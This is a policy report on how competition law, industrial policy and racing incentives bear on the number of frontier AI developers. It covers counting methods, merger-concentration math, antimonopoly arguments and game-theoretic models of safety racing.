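# Competition enforcement and the number of frontier AI developers

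## Frontier developers and the tools that affect their number

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models itself rather than building products on someone else's, and few organisations do this. Three American companies appear on nearly every list of frontier developers in late 2026: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT and ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, Amazon and a few Chinese companies appear on only some lists.

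Governments can try to change the number of frontier AI developers. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, lets agencies and courts act against monopolies, mergers and agreements between rivals. Subsidies, public purchasing and export controls favour some producers and hinder others. People who agree that these tools matter disagree about how to use them. Some want more developers, so that no single company holds too much power. Others want fewer, because they fear that many rivals will race one another and neglect safety. A third group would leave the number to the market. All three groups need to know how many frontier developers there are now, which depends heavily on the test used to decide who counts as one.

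### Counting by capability

The most direct way to count frontier developers is to rank their models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Google's best model had 50, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, had 46. The number of frontier developers depends on the cutoff, which the ranking does not set. Including Anthropic, two developers were within five points of the top score, three within ten, and at least four within twelve.

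The number of developers also depends on the date of the count. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed a new Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 60, ahead of the October leader and behind only Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone who had counted two developers in October would have had to count three in November.

The choice of tasks also affects how many developers count as frontier. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of its evaluations in October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) grew from 3 points to 12. Five companies, including Moonshot and Meta, each led at least one of the nine evaluations. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a separate set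 of 206 tasks from commercially valuable fields such as chip design and finance.

The website Arena, which asks people to vote between anonymous answers, produces a very different order. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in the week to 22 November Google took the first three places, Meta came fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh. The best Chinese model was 22nd. Votes show which answers people like, so they are a weaker guide to capability than a test with right and wrong answers, but they are a reason not to leave Meta out. There is a similar case for including xAI, whose Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August against 63 for the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), which uses the name SpaceXAI for xAI. That score came from an older version of the index, so it cannot be compared with the autumn scores.

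Measuring the gap in time avoids some of this trouble. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a single continuous scale and identifies when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score as each open-weight model. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be longer.

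The legal scholars Goldstein and Salib (2026) define the frontier more narrowly. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, they counted "three, maybe three and a half" players: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and possibly xAI. They treated Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team as "fast followers", whose models roughly match the frontier of six months earlier at a fraction of the cost. Whether fast followers belong in the count depends on its purpose, because they compete for customers but do not lead in capability.

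On this evidence, there appear to be three developers at the front and about seven within roughly six months of it. The seven are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon in the United States, and Moonshot in China. The evidence for including Meta and xAI is weaker than for the others. Alibaba could be an eighth, since Arena voters ranked its Qwen 3.8 Max slightly above Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Of the seven, only Moonshot and Amazon publish the weights of their best models.

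### Counting by compute or by signature

Legislators wanted a test that a company could apply to itself before release, so they chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", though the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning. It imposes heavier duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

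A common rule of thumb gives a model's training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per word-piece × word-pieces of training text

Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, reported in 2024 that it had trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on 9 trillion word-pieces. That took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the European threshold. DeepSeek's V3, from the same year, used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion word-pieces, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Yet Goldstein and Salib cite V3 as one of the models that had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A compute test can therefore count a company that is not near the top of any ranking and miss one that is close behind the leaders.

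A compute threshold is also hard to apply from outside, because developers now seldom publish their compute figures. Judging by their scale, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly exceed the European threshold, and Nvidia's own figures show that it does too. The same five companies probably also exceed the Californian threshold. It is unclear how many Chinese developers exceed either one. As compute gets cheaper, more companies will cross any fixed threshold, whether or not they are gaining on the leaders.

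The last list is political and comes from a voluntary White House accord on AI safety that six companies signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as addressed to companies that train and deploy frontier models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) names the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia still trains its own models, and one appears in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, though for its quick responses rather than its intelligence. The list includes neither Amazon nor any Chinese company.

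| Test | US developers | Chinese developers | Best model open-weight | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points of the leader, October 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | none | none | 2 |
| Within 10 points of the leader, October 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | none | none | 3 |
| Within roughly six months of the leader, December 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon | Moonshot | Amazon, Moonshot | about 7 |
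| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ operations (estimate) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | unclear | Nvidia | at least 6 |
| California's SB 53, 10²⁶ operations (estimate) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI | unclear | none of the five | probably 5 or more |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | none | Nvidia | 6 |

### Why a count is not a measure of concentration

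Competition agencies rarely rely only on the number of companies, because a market with five companies of equal size is very different from one with a giant and four small rivals. Their usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which squares each company's market share in percent and adds up the results. The index ranges from close to zero, for a market with a great many tiny companies, to 100², or 10,000, for a market with a single company.

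If five companies each have 20% of a market, the index is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them merge, the new company has 40%, and the index rises by 800 to 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. A merger of companies with shares *a* and *b* always adds 2*ab* to the index (here, 2 × 20 × 20 = 800), because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount.

US agencies would presume this merger illegal. *Guideline 1* of the 2023 merger guidelines, issued jointly by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), applies that presumption when a merger raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market. The example exceeds both the 1,800 and the 30% thresholds. If all the companies are the same size, whether a merger crosses the 1,800 threshold depends on how many there are. A merger of two out of seven leaves the index at about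 1,837 and triggers the presumption, while a merger of two out of eight leaves it at about 1,563 and does not.

The previous guidelines, from 2010, were more lenient. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines* explains that they applied the presumption only when a merger raised the index by more than 200 and left it above 2,500. Under those thresholds, a merger of two out of five equal companies would still have triggered the presumption, but a merger of two out of six would not, because it leaves the index at about 2,222. The Trump administration kept the 2023 version when it took office, and Global Legal Post's *United States* (2026) described it as in use in July 2026, with the possibility of revision left open. Companies can rebut the presumption, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the guidelines, as a statement of agency policy, do not bind courts.

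If five companies instead have shares of 80, 5, 5, 5 and 5%, the count is the same as before, but the index is 6,500. The number of developers falls to four whether two of the small companies merge or the largest company buys one of them, but the effect on the index differs. The first merger raises it by only 50, and no presumption applies, while the second raises it by 800.

Market shares are hard to measure for frontier AI. Shares of revenue, users and computing work can all differ, and a developer that gives its weights away may earn little from a model that still holds down everyone else's prices. According to the Department of Justice, the agencies may count "significant competitors" instead when shares are hard to measure, or when a wide gap separates the main competitors from the rest. A count is also useful to someone worried about racing, because a developer with few customers can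 still push the others to move faster if its next model might be the best in the world. Customer shares matter mostly for concerns about prices.

### The tools

In the United States, monopoly cases rest on section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits monopolisation, attempts to monopolise and conspiracies to monopolise (Chambers, *Merger Control 2026*, 2026). The government or a private plaintiff has to show that a company holds monopoly power and gained or kept it by excluding rivals, not just by having a better product. A court that finds a breach can order remedies ranging from a ban on certain contracts to a divestiture, which is a forced sale of part of the business. In AI, such remedies would mostly add developers indirectly. A company that dominates search or phone software can put its own AI assistant in front of an enormous audience, so an order that opens those channels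 might let a rival earn enough to keep training frontier models. A break-up could add a developer directly if the divested business takes models, staff and compute with it, but it could also remove one, because a company that loses its monopoly profits may stop funding frontier training.

Merger control mainly prevents the loss of existing developers. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, and it covers purchases of shares and assets as well as full takeovers. Companies must notify the agencies of most large deals in advance and then wait, usually for 30 days. According to Chambers, the basic threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, regardless of market share, and even a small minority stake can require notification. The agencies can also challenge smaller deals and deals that have already closed, but they must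 go to court to stop one. If they succeed, the two developers stay separate, at least for a time. However, a struggling developer that cannot sell itself may shut down, which would reduce the number of developers anyway.

The ban on agreements between rivals protects their independence, which a count of companies does not measure. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing and the division of markets almost automatically, and weigh the harms and benefits of most other arrangements. If two developers agreed that one would leave coding to the other, the count would still be two, but customers who wanted a coding model would have one fewer developer to choose from. The same rule can also reduce the number of frontier developers. Two smaller developers that want to pool their compute for one training run have to consider whether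 a court would accept the arrangement, and if they decide not to risk it, both may fall behind. The rule also matters for safety, because a joint promise to delay new models is an agreement between rivals to hold back a product.

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance, whereas a monopoly case concerns a company's past conduct. The Act applies to "gatekeepers", which the European Commission designates mainly by size. The thresholds are at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or €75 billion in market value, plus a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union. A gatekeeper must let people change default settings, may not favour its own services in search rankings, and may not combine personal data across services without consent. The Commission does not have to prove harm to competition each time. The Act as passed in 2022 lists ten kinds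 of service, including search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing (the renting out of compute), but AI models are not a separate category. The Act would therefore affect the number of developers through access to users, because a new developer could reach or keep phone users without the consent of the company that makes the phone's software. This lowers the cost of finding customers but not the cost of training models.

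Industrial policy, such as subsidies, public purchasing and trade controls, can directly affect training costs. A government can pay for a data centre, promise to buy a domestic company's models, or give researchers access to a public supercomputer. Any of these might sustain a developer through years when private investors would not. A government can also deny foreign developers the chips they need, which may push some of them out or persuade their own government to fund both them and a domestic chip industry. None of these measures requires proof that anyone broke the law. Officials can choose which developer to fund, but if they choose badly, the country may end up with one that trains its own models but never gets near the frontier.

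## The case for more developers

Many advocates of having more frontier developers call their approach antimonopoly. Two American law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), apply it to AI most fully in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They define antimonopoly tools, which include antitrust law, as policies that address the economic, political and social drawbacks of monopolies and oligopolies (markets with only a few sellers). They are mainly concerned with control over things that other businesses cannot do without, and adding model developers is only one way to loosen that control.

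### Four layers of production

Narechania and Sitaraman divide AI production into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Each layer depends on those below it, so a company that controls a lower layer has power over companies in the layers above.

They found very little competition in chips. Press estimates from 2023 gave Nvidia 80 to 95% of the market for the graphics chips that AI runs on. Nvidia designs these chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Samsung was the only other company making chips as small and powerful. The machines that print the smallest chips cost up to $200 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML sold them.

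In cloud computing, Amazon had over 30% of the market, Microsoft nearly 20%, and Google came third. Data centres cost so much that few companies can build them at scale. Customers find it hard to leave because they may have to rewrite their software and pay a fee to take their data out. Some businesses said that even a 20% discount would not persuade them to switch.

Narechania and Sitaraman gave two reasons to expect few companies to survive in the model layer. First, training a model costs a great deal before it earns any revenue. Second, developers can learn from their users, so a popular model brings in new data that improves it and attracts more users. They concluded that in many fields only one or a few foundation models (general models that others build on) were likely to emerge for each type of application.

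Start-ups that build applications may depend on companies they compete with, even though the application layer looks more open because new products appear constantly. A start-up's writing assistant, for example, might run on OpenAI's model in Microsoft's data centres, while both companies sell their own writing tools.

The market figures in this account date from 2020 to 2023, but a June 2026 OECD policy brief still found chips, cloud and data concentrated. It also found that different developers had repeatedly taken the lead in models, which fits the count of about seven developers within six months of the frontier. This counts against the prediction that user data would give early leaders an insurmountable advantage, as does the fact that DeepSeek caught up with GPT-4o.

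The argument that high costs limit the number of developers has held up better. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged that the market for general-purpose models is an oligopoly because they cost so much to develop. Even Apple, which could afford to train a frontier model, chose to rely on Google.

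Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open-weight models solve the problem. Anyone running one still has to rent compute, often from one of the three big cloud providers. Licences can also keep rivals out. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 required Meta's permission for any application with more than 700 million users. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, is more hopeful. In *Lina Khan on AI and More* (2026), an interview with the economist Paul Krugman, she described open models as a possible source of new competition.

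### Five kinds of power

The big AI companies have at least five kinds of power, which their critics often treat as one. Having more developers would affect each kind differently.

Narechania and Sitaraman expect developers with few rivals to charge more for access to their models. The clearest recent example of power over prices involves a software bundle rather than model access. In 2025, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its home office software and raised the price. In Australia, the Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 a year. The Australian competition regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot from about 2.7 million subscribers. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. Its power over these customers came from Word and Excel, so another frontier developer would have done little for them, though another popular office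 suite might have helped.

Power over access to models is a more direct concern. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply cut access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf could still offer its customers models from Google and others, and it regained full access in July after a different company bought it. A product built on the only good model would have had no alternative. Having more developers helps most clearly in such cases, as long as their models are close substitutes.

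In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) instead propose a rule barring developers from using unjust differences in price, speed or quality to hold back applications that compete with their own. Wheeler is a former chair of the US communications regulator, which long enforced similar duties on telephone companies.

The third kind is power over public information. Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly think tank, cites evidence that these summaries cut clicks to publishers by about 40%. Publishers need those clicks to pay for the reporting that Google summarises. Khan told Krugman that Google used to be "a turnstile to the rest of the web" and now keeps people within its own services. More developers would give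 readers other places to ask questions, and perhaps a wider range of answers, but publishers lose visits whichever company writes the summary.

The Open Markets Institute expects AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, to extend this problem from news to commerce. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, notes that people already use agents to book restaurants and compare health insurance. If most people relied on one or two agents, the companies behind them could decide which restaurants and insurers customers saw. This is a forecast, but Google's treatment of publishers makes it plausible.

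Power over lawmakers comes partly from money. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. OpenAI had reported $260,000 for 2023. Election spending is larger. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, which opposes candidates who favour strict state AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

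In this case, AI companies and their executives spent some of their money on opposing sides, though spending doesn't prove influence. This supports having several developers, but only while they disagree. When they all want the same thing, such as cheap electricity or low taxes, having more developers may only increase the number of lobbyists.

The last kind arises when critical systems all rely on one supplier. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine hospitals that all use the same diagnostic model, which has a flaw that produces plausible but wrong diagnoses. Doctors would have no other model to compare it with. A milder real case occurred on 18 November 2025, when a faulty file at Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for about a fifth of all websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users for hours. A customer who paid for both as a precaution could have lost access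 to both. Extra developers make such systems safer only if they do not share suppliers or make the same mistakes.

### The worry about innovation

Narechania and Sitaraman also expect an oligopoly to produce fewer new ideas. A cloud provider or developer can see which applications succeed and copy them. Investors who expect this stay away, leaving what venture capitalists call a "kill zone" around the dominant company. Khan adds that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a conflict of interest because they rent out compute, so they may earn more from wasteful models than from efficient ones. She sees DeepSeek's cheaply trained model as a sign that American companies had neglected efficiency.

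She also argues that monopolies are good at incremental improvements, while breakthroughs tend to come from outsiders. The history of AI supports only part of this. As Krugman pointed out to her, the idea behind today's language models came from Google, which already dominated search, and other companies turned it into popular products. Khan cites the way competition brought the idea into use, but someone who wants fewer developers could just as easily cite the original research, which Google's profits paid for.

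### Why rules in advance

Narechania and Sitaraman do not think lawsuits alone can prevent these harms, because the Supreme Court has made several kinds of monopoly case hard to win. A plaintiff who accuses a company of selling below cost to ruin a rival must show that the company could later recover its losses. A developer could therefore offer cheap access to its models for years before anyone could prove that it broke the law.

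A 2009 case about AT&T is even closer to the situation of AI start-ups. Internet providers rented lines from AT&T and also competed with it for customers. They complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own service cheaply, which left them no room for profit. The Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no duty to deal with these rivals in the wholesale market, and so had no duty to treat them as well as it treated itself. A court could reject a similar claim from an application maker that buys model access from a competitor.

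Some lower courts have recognised a duty to share an "essential facility" that rivals cannot reproduce. In 2004 the Supreme Court declined to adopt or reject this doctrine, and warned that forced sharing might discourage investment.

Even a winnable case takes years and binds only one company. Many private plaintiffs are reluctant to sue because they buy chips, compute or model access from the company they would have to take to court. Meanwhile, the market may develop a structure that a court cannot undo. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore want lawmakers and agencies to set rules early. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that regulators know too little about a technology while it is new, and that by the time they know enough, its makers are powerful enough to resist them.

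Narechania and Sitaraman accept that a badly designed rule may keep newcomers out, and their preference for agencies over courts depends on agencies acting in the public interest. Khan is not confident that they will at the moment, and told Krugman that there was "a very serious risk of capture", with the largest companies using their access to the White House to get favourable rules. Those companies have more to gain from capturing an agency if it writes detailed rules for AI, whereas they cannot lobby judges, though courts are slower.

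Khan also thinks existing law reaches further than many people assume. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) reports her argument that the FTC's power over "unfair methods of competition" covers developers who behave dangerously while knowing that this may force rivals to do the same. She relies on a 1934 Supreme Court decision about a company that sold children sweets with a gambling element. Competitors who thought this was wrong had to copy it or lose business. If the argument worked for AI, a country could have many developers and still punish the most reckless. But the FTC would first have to show which releases were dangerous, which is much harder for frontier models than for sweets.

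### Which remedies would add developers

Narechania and Sitaraman borrow many of their remedies from the regulation of railways, telephones and electricity. Most would protect businesses that depend on AI companies, and only some would bring in new frontier developers.

| Remedy | What it would do | Likely effect on the number of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Separating cloud from models | Stop cloud providers from also selling their own models | Unclear |
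| Equal access to chips and cloud | Make suppliers serve all customers on the same terms | Could add some |
| Equal access to models | Make developers treat outside applications like their own | None directly; protects application makers |
| Price regulation | Let a regulator set or cap prices | None directly; protects customers |
| Common technical standards | Make it easier to switch between clouds or models | Could help newcomers win customers |
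| Shared training | Let rivals improve one model together without pooling their raw data | Could add sellers, but not independent models |
| Public compute | Offer government-run computing at a set price | Could add some if it were large enough |
| Grants for smaller producers | Pay for new capacity, as the US did for chips with a $52.7 billion programme | Indirect when the money goes to chipmakers |
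| Cooperatives | Give users ownership and control of a company | None directly; changes who is in charge |

Separating cloud businesses from model businesses is probably the most far-reaching of these. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, supports it. *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* (von Thun, 2023), written for the Open Markets Institute, also supports it. Independent developers would no longer have to buy compute from companies that compete with them. But Google and Amazon are two of the seven developers near the frontier. The count would stay at seven if investors funded their model businesses as separate companies, but it could fall to five if they didn't.

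AI Now would also stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. That would reduce Nvidia's influence over its customers, but it would also remove a source of funding for new entrants, so it too could reduce the number of developers.

The remedies most likely to add developers lower the cost of compute or make it easier to obtain. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, has more competition among compute providers as its first goal. Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies in control. The main proposals in its current programme are rules on equal treatment, transparency, liability and technical compatibility, all of which a country could adopt without gaining any developers.

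The number of developers could also fall without any change in policy. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) compares AI to the railway booms and warns that dominant companies could absorb weakened rivals after a crash unless regulators act first. For antimonopolists, blocking mergers in a downturn may therefore matter as much as helping new companies start.

### Two objections

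Much of the antimonopoly case is about political power, but antitrust courts measure market power. A judge will not block a merger on the grounds that the merged company would have too much influence in Congress. Political power also does not track market power. Meta trails the leaders on most tests of capability but spends far more on lobbying than OpenAI or Anthropic. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 US elections, and his fortune came mostly from cars and rockets, not from xAI.

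Narechania and Sitaraman define antitrust as only one of the tools of antimonopoly, so legislators can act on political grounds even if judges cannot. But the political part of the case then needs new laws, and the companies whose influence worries antimonopolists will lobby over them. Until such laws pass, enforcers have to win on economic grounds and hope that the companies' political power shrinks as well.

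The other objection is that five giants may be no more accountable than three. A standard economic model, named after Antoine Cournot, gives a partial answer for prices. Suppose that *n* identical companies each decide how much to sell, and that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If *a* is the highest price any customer would pay and *c* is the cost of supplying one more unit, then:

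price − *c* = (*a* − *c*) / (*n* + 1)

A monopolist's markup is half the gap between *a* and *c*. With three companies it is a quarter, and with five it is a sixth. Going from one company to three therefore halves the markup, and going from three to five cuts the remaining markup by a third, a smaller but still worthwhile reduction. The model assumes that the companies do not collude and that their products are identical, and neither assumption is certain to hold for frontier AI.

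Access follows a similar pattern, since a start-up refused by two of five developers can still try the other three. Political accountability does not, because five companies can share a trade association as easily as three can, and six rivals signed the same White House accord. Khan dismissed the accord within days. She compared it to social media companies' earlier promises to police themselves and called on Congress to legislate, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

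Her answer to the objection is, in effect, that no plausible number of companies can replace the law. Narechania and Sitaraman's remedies support this view, because equal-access rules and public compute would limit three companies as well as they would limit five. More developers would still give customers alternatives and make it harder for any one company to use AI to seize political power outright. But on lobbying and the loss of readers to AI summaries, antimonopolists have a much better case for regulation than for more developers.

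## The case for fewer developers

People who want fewer frontier developers worry less about prices than about racing, which means developing faster than they otherwise would because a rival might get there first. A developer that spends three more months testing a model gives its competitors three months to release theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, warns that a careful company may lose market share because of such a delay. It adds that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so a company that skips the tests does not bear all of the resulting harm.

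Both problems already exist with two developers. The case for fewer developers also relies on the claim that each additional rival makes everyone less careful. Researchers have examined this claim mostly with mathematical models, and their answers depend on what they assume about the prize, the danger and how much developers know about each other.

### A race between teams

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has its own fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and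 otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its own AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The runner-up therefore holds back only if

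*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it in first place, which is Δ / *e*, or full safety if its lead is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity were half as great, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.4.

Extra teams increase the danger because they shrink the lead. If capabilities are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, *n* teams divide that range into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the expected lead is 1/(*n* + 1). With enmity of 1, safety equals the lead, and the expected risk is

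1 − 1/(*n* + 1) = *n*/(*n* + 1)

That is 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five. Armstrong and colleagues give the general formula for this case as 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), where µ is the top of the capability range. It produces the same numbers when µ and *e* are both 1.

A team with no rivals would take every precaution because it loses nothing by going slowly, so its risk is zero. Adding one rival raises the risk to 67%, and adding three more raises it by only another 17 percentage points. Enmity matters about as much as the number of teams. The same paper's formulas give five teams with enmity of 0.5 a risk of 67%, the same as two teams with enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams as well as encouraging them to merge.

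Adding teams can also make this race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, and a larger field makes it less likely that a weak team will win. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. But adding teams lowers the risk only if the teams are fairly friendly or the technology is one where cutting corners gains little speed.

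### Why two rivals may be the worst number

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that adding competitors beyond two can reduce recklessness. In Polborn's model, each of *N* developers decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a stronger product, which improves the developer's chance of winning, but the least restricted product determines the risk of a catastrophe for everyone.

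A catastrophe costs each developer 1, losing the competition costs nothing, and winning is worth π. If all the developers are equally strict, the temptation for one of them to loosen its restrictions is proportional to

π(*N* − 1) / (*N*(*N* + π))

If winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe (π = 0.1), this temptation falls by about a third as the number of developers grows from two to five, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins when there are more competitors. When π is 1, the temptation is the same with three developers as with two, and when π is larger, it is stronger with three. Polborn's result therefore applies to developers that fear a catastrophe more than they want to win.

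All the developers end up equally reckless, because a stricter one would weaken its own product without making anyone safer. The developer most eager to win limits how careful they can all be. This undercuts the reassurance about having more developers, since each new one could be more reckless than the existing ones.

A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached the more familiar conclusion with a different model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* assumes that companies have limited resources to divide between speed and safety. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can do.) In Polborn's earlier model, the only drawback of restrictions was a weaker product, whereas here safety uses up resources that could have gone to speed. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed,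 which raises the risk of catastrophe.

They also found a critical market size below which a company expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work. A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

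The critical size also affects whether limiting resources makes the race safer. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a small enough market companies spend some of them on safety, which can lower the risk. Dziuda therefore favours both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Capping every company's compute in a market with few companies might make the race less safe.

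### How much racing speeds things up

These models show whether safety rises or falls but give little indication of how long a race would last. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies one scenario, a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute among research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers, with the safety share fixed at 5%.

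The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has yet. In Gan's model it is

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress] × e^(−*S*)

*F* is capability, which rises from 0 to 1 during the takeoff period. *h*(*F*) is the danger of running a model at that level, even if progress stops. *k*(*F*) is the danger of moving to a new level that nobody yet understands, so it matters more when progress is fast. *S* is accumulated safety knowledge, and a year of safety research at the assumed rate cuts the hazard to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

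Slowing down therefore means that developers know more about safety when they reach each level, but they also spend longer there, which adds risk. If the hazard over the whole period adds up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a probability of about 11%.

Slowing down also takes a large cut in research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress. If a developer spends *x*% of its compute on capability research, then with Gan's numbers the takeoff period lasts *T* months, where

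2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1)

When *x* is 50, the right-hand side is 2^1.5 and the period lasts 18 months. When *x* is 25, the right-hand side is about 3.59 and the period lasts 22.1 months. Halving research adds only about four months, because progress slows by less than half and the developer's compute keeps growing.

Gan gives two reasons why competing developers go faster than they would under a common rule on research. One is that a catastrophe would destroy the value of every developer, but each counts only its own loss. The other is that they are competing for a commercial prize. In the model, a developer that arrives a year before two equally matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three arrive together.

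Gan then asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard *H* before developers would accept it:

common rule: *r* = 0.25 percentage points

racing: *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 0.75 + 7.5 ≈ 8.3 percentage points

Here *N* is the number of developers (three), *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, *κ* measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. A racing developer requires 33 times as much added safety to accept a month's delay as the industry would under a common rule, and most of the difference comes from the prize.

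| Three developers | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

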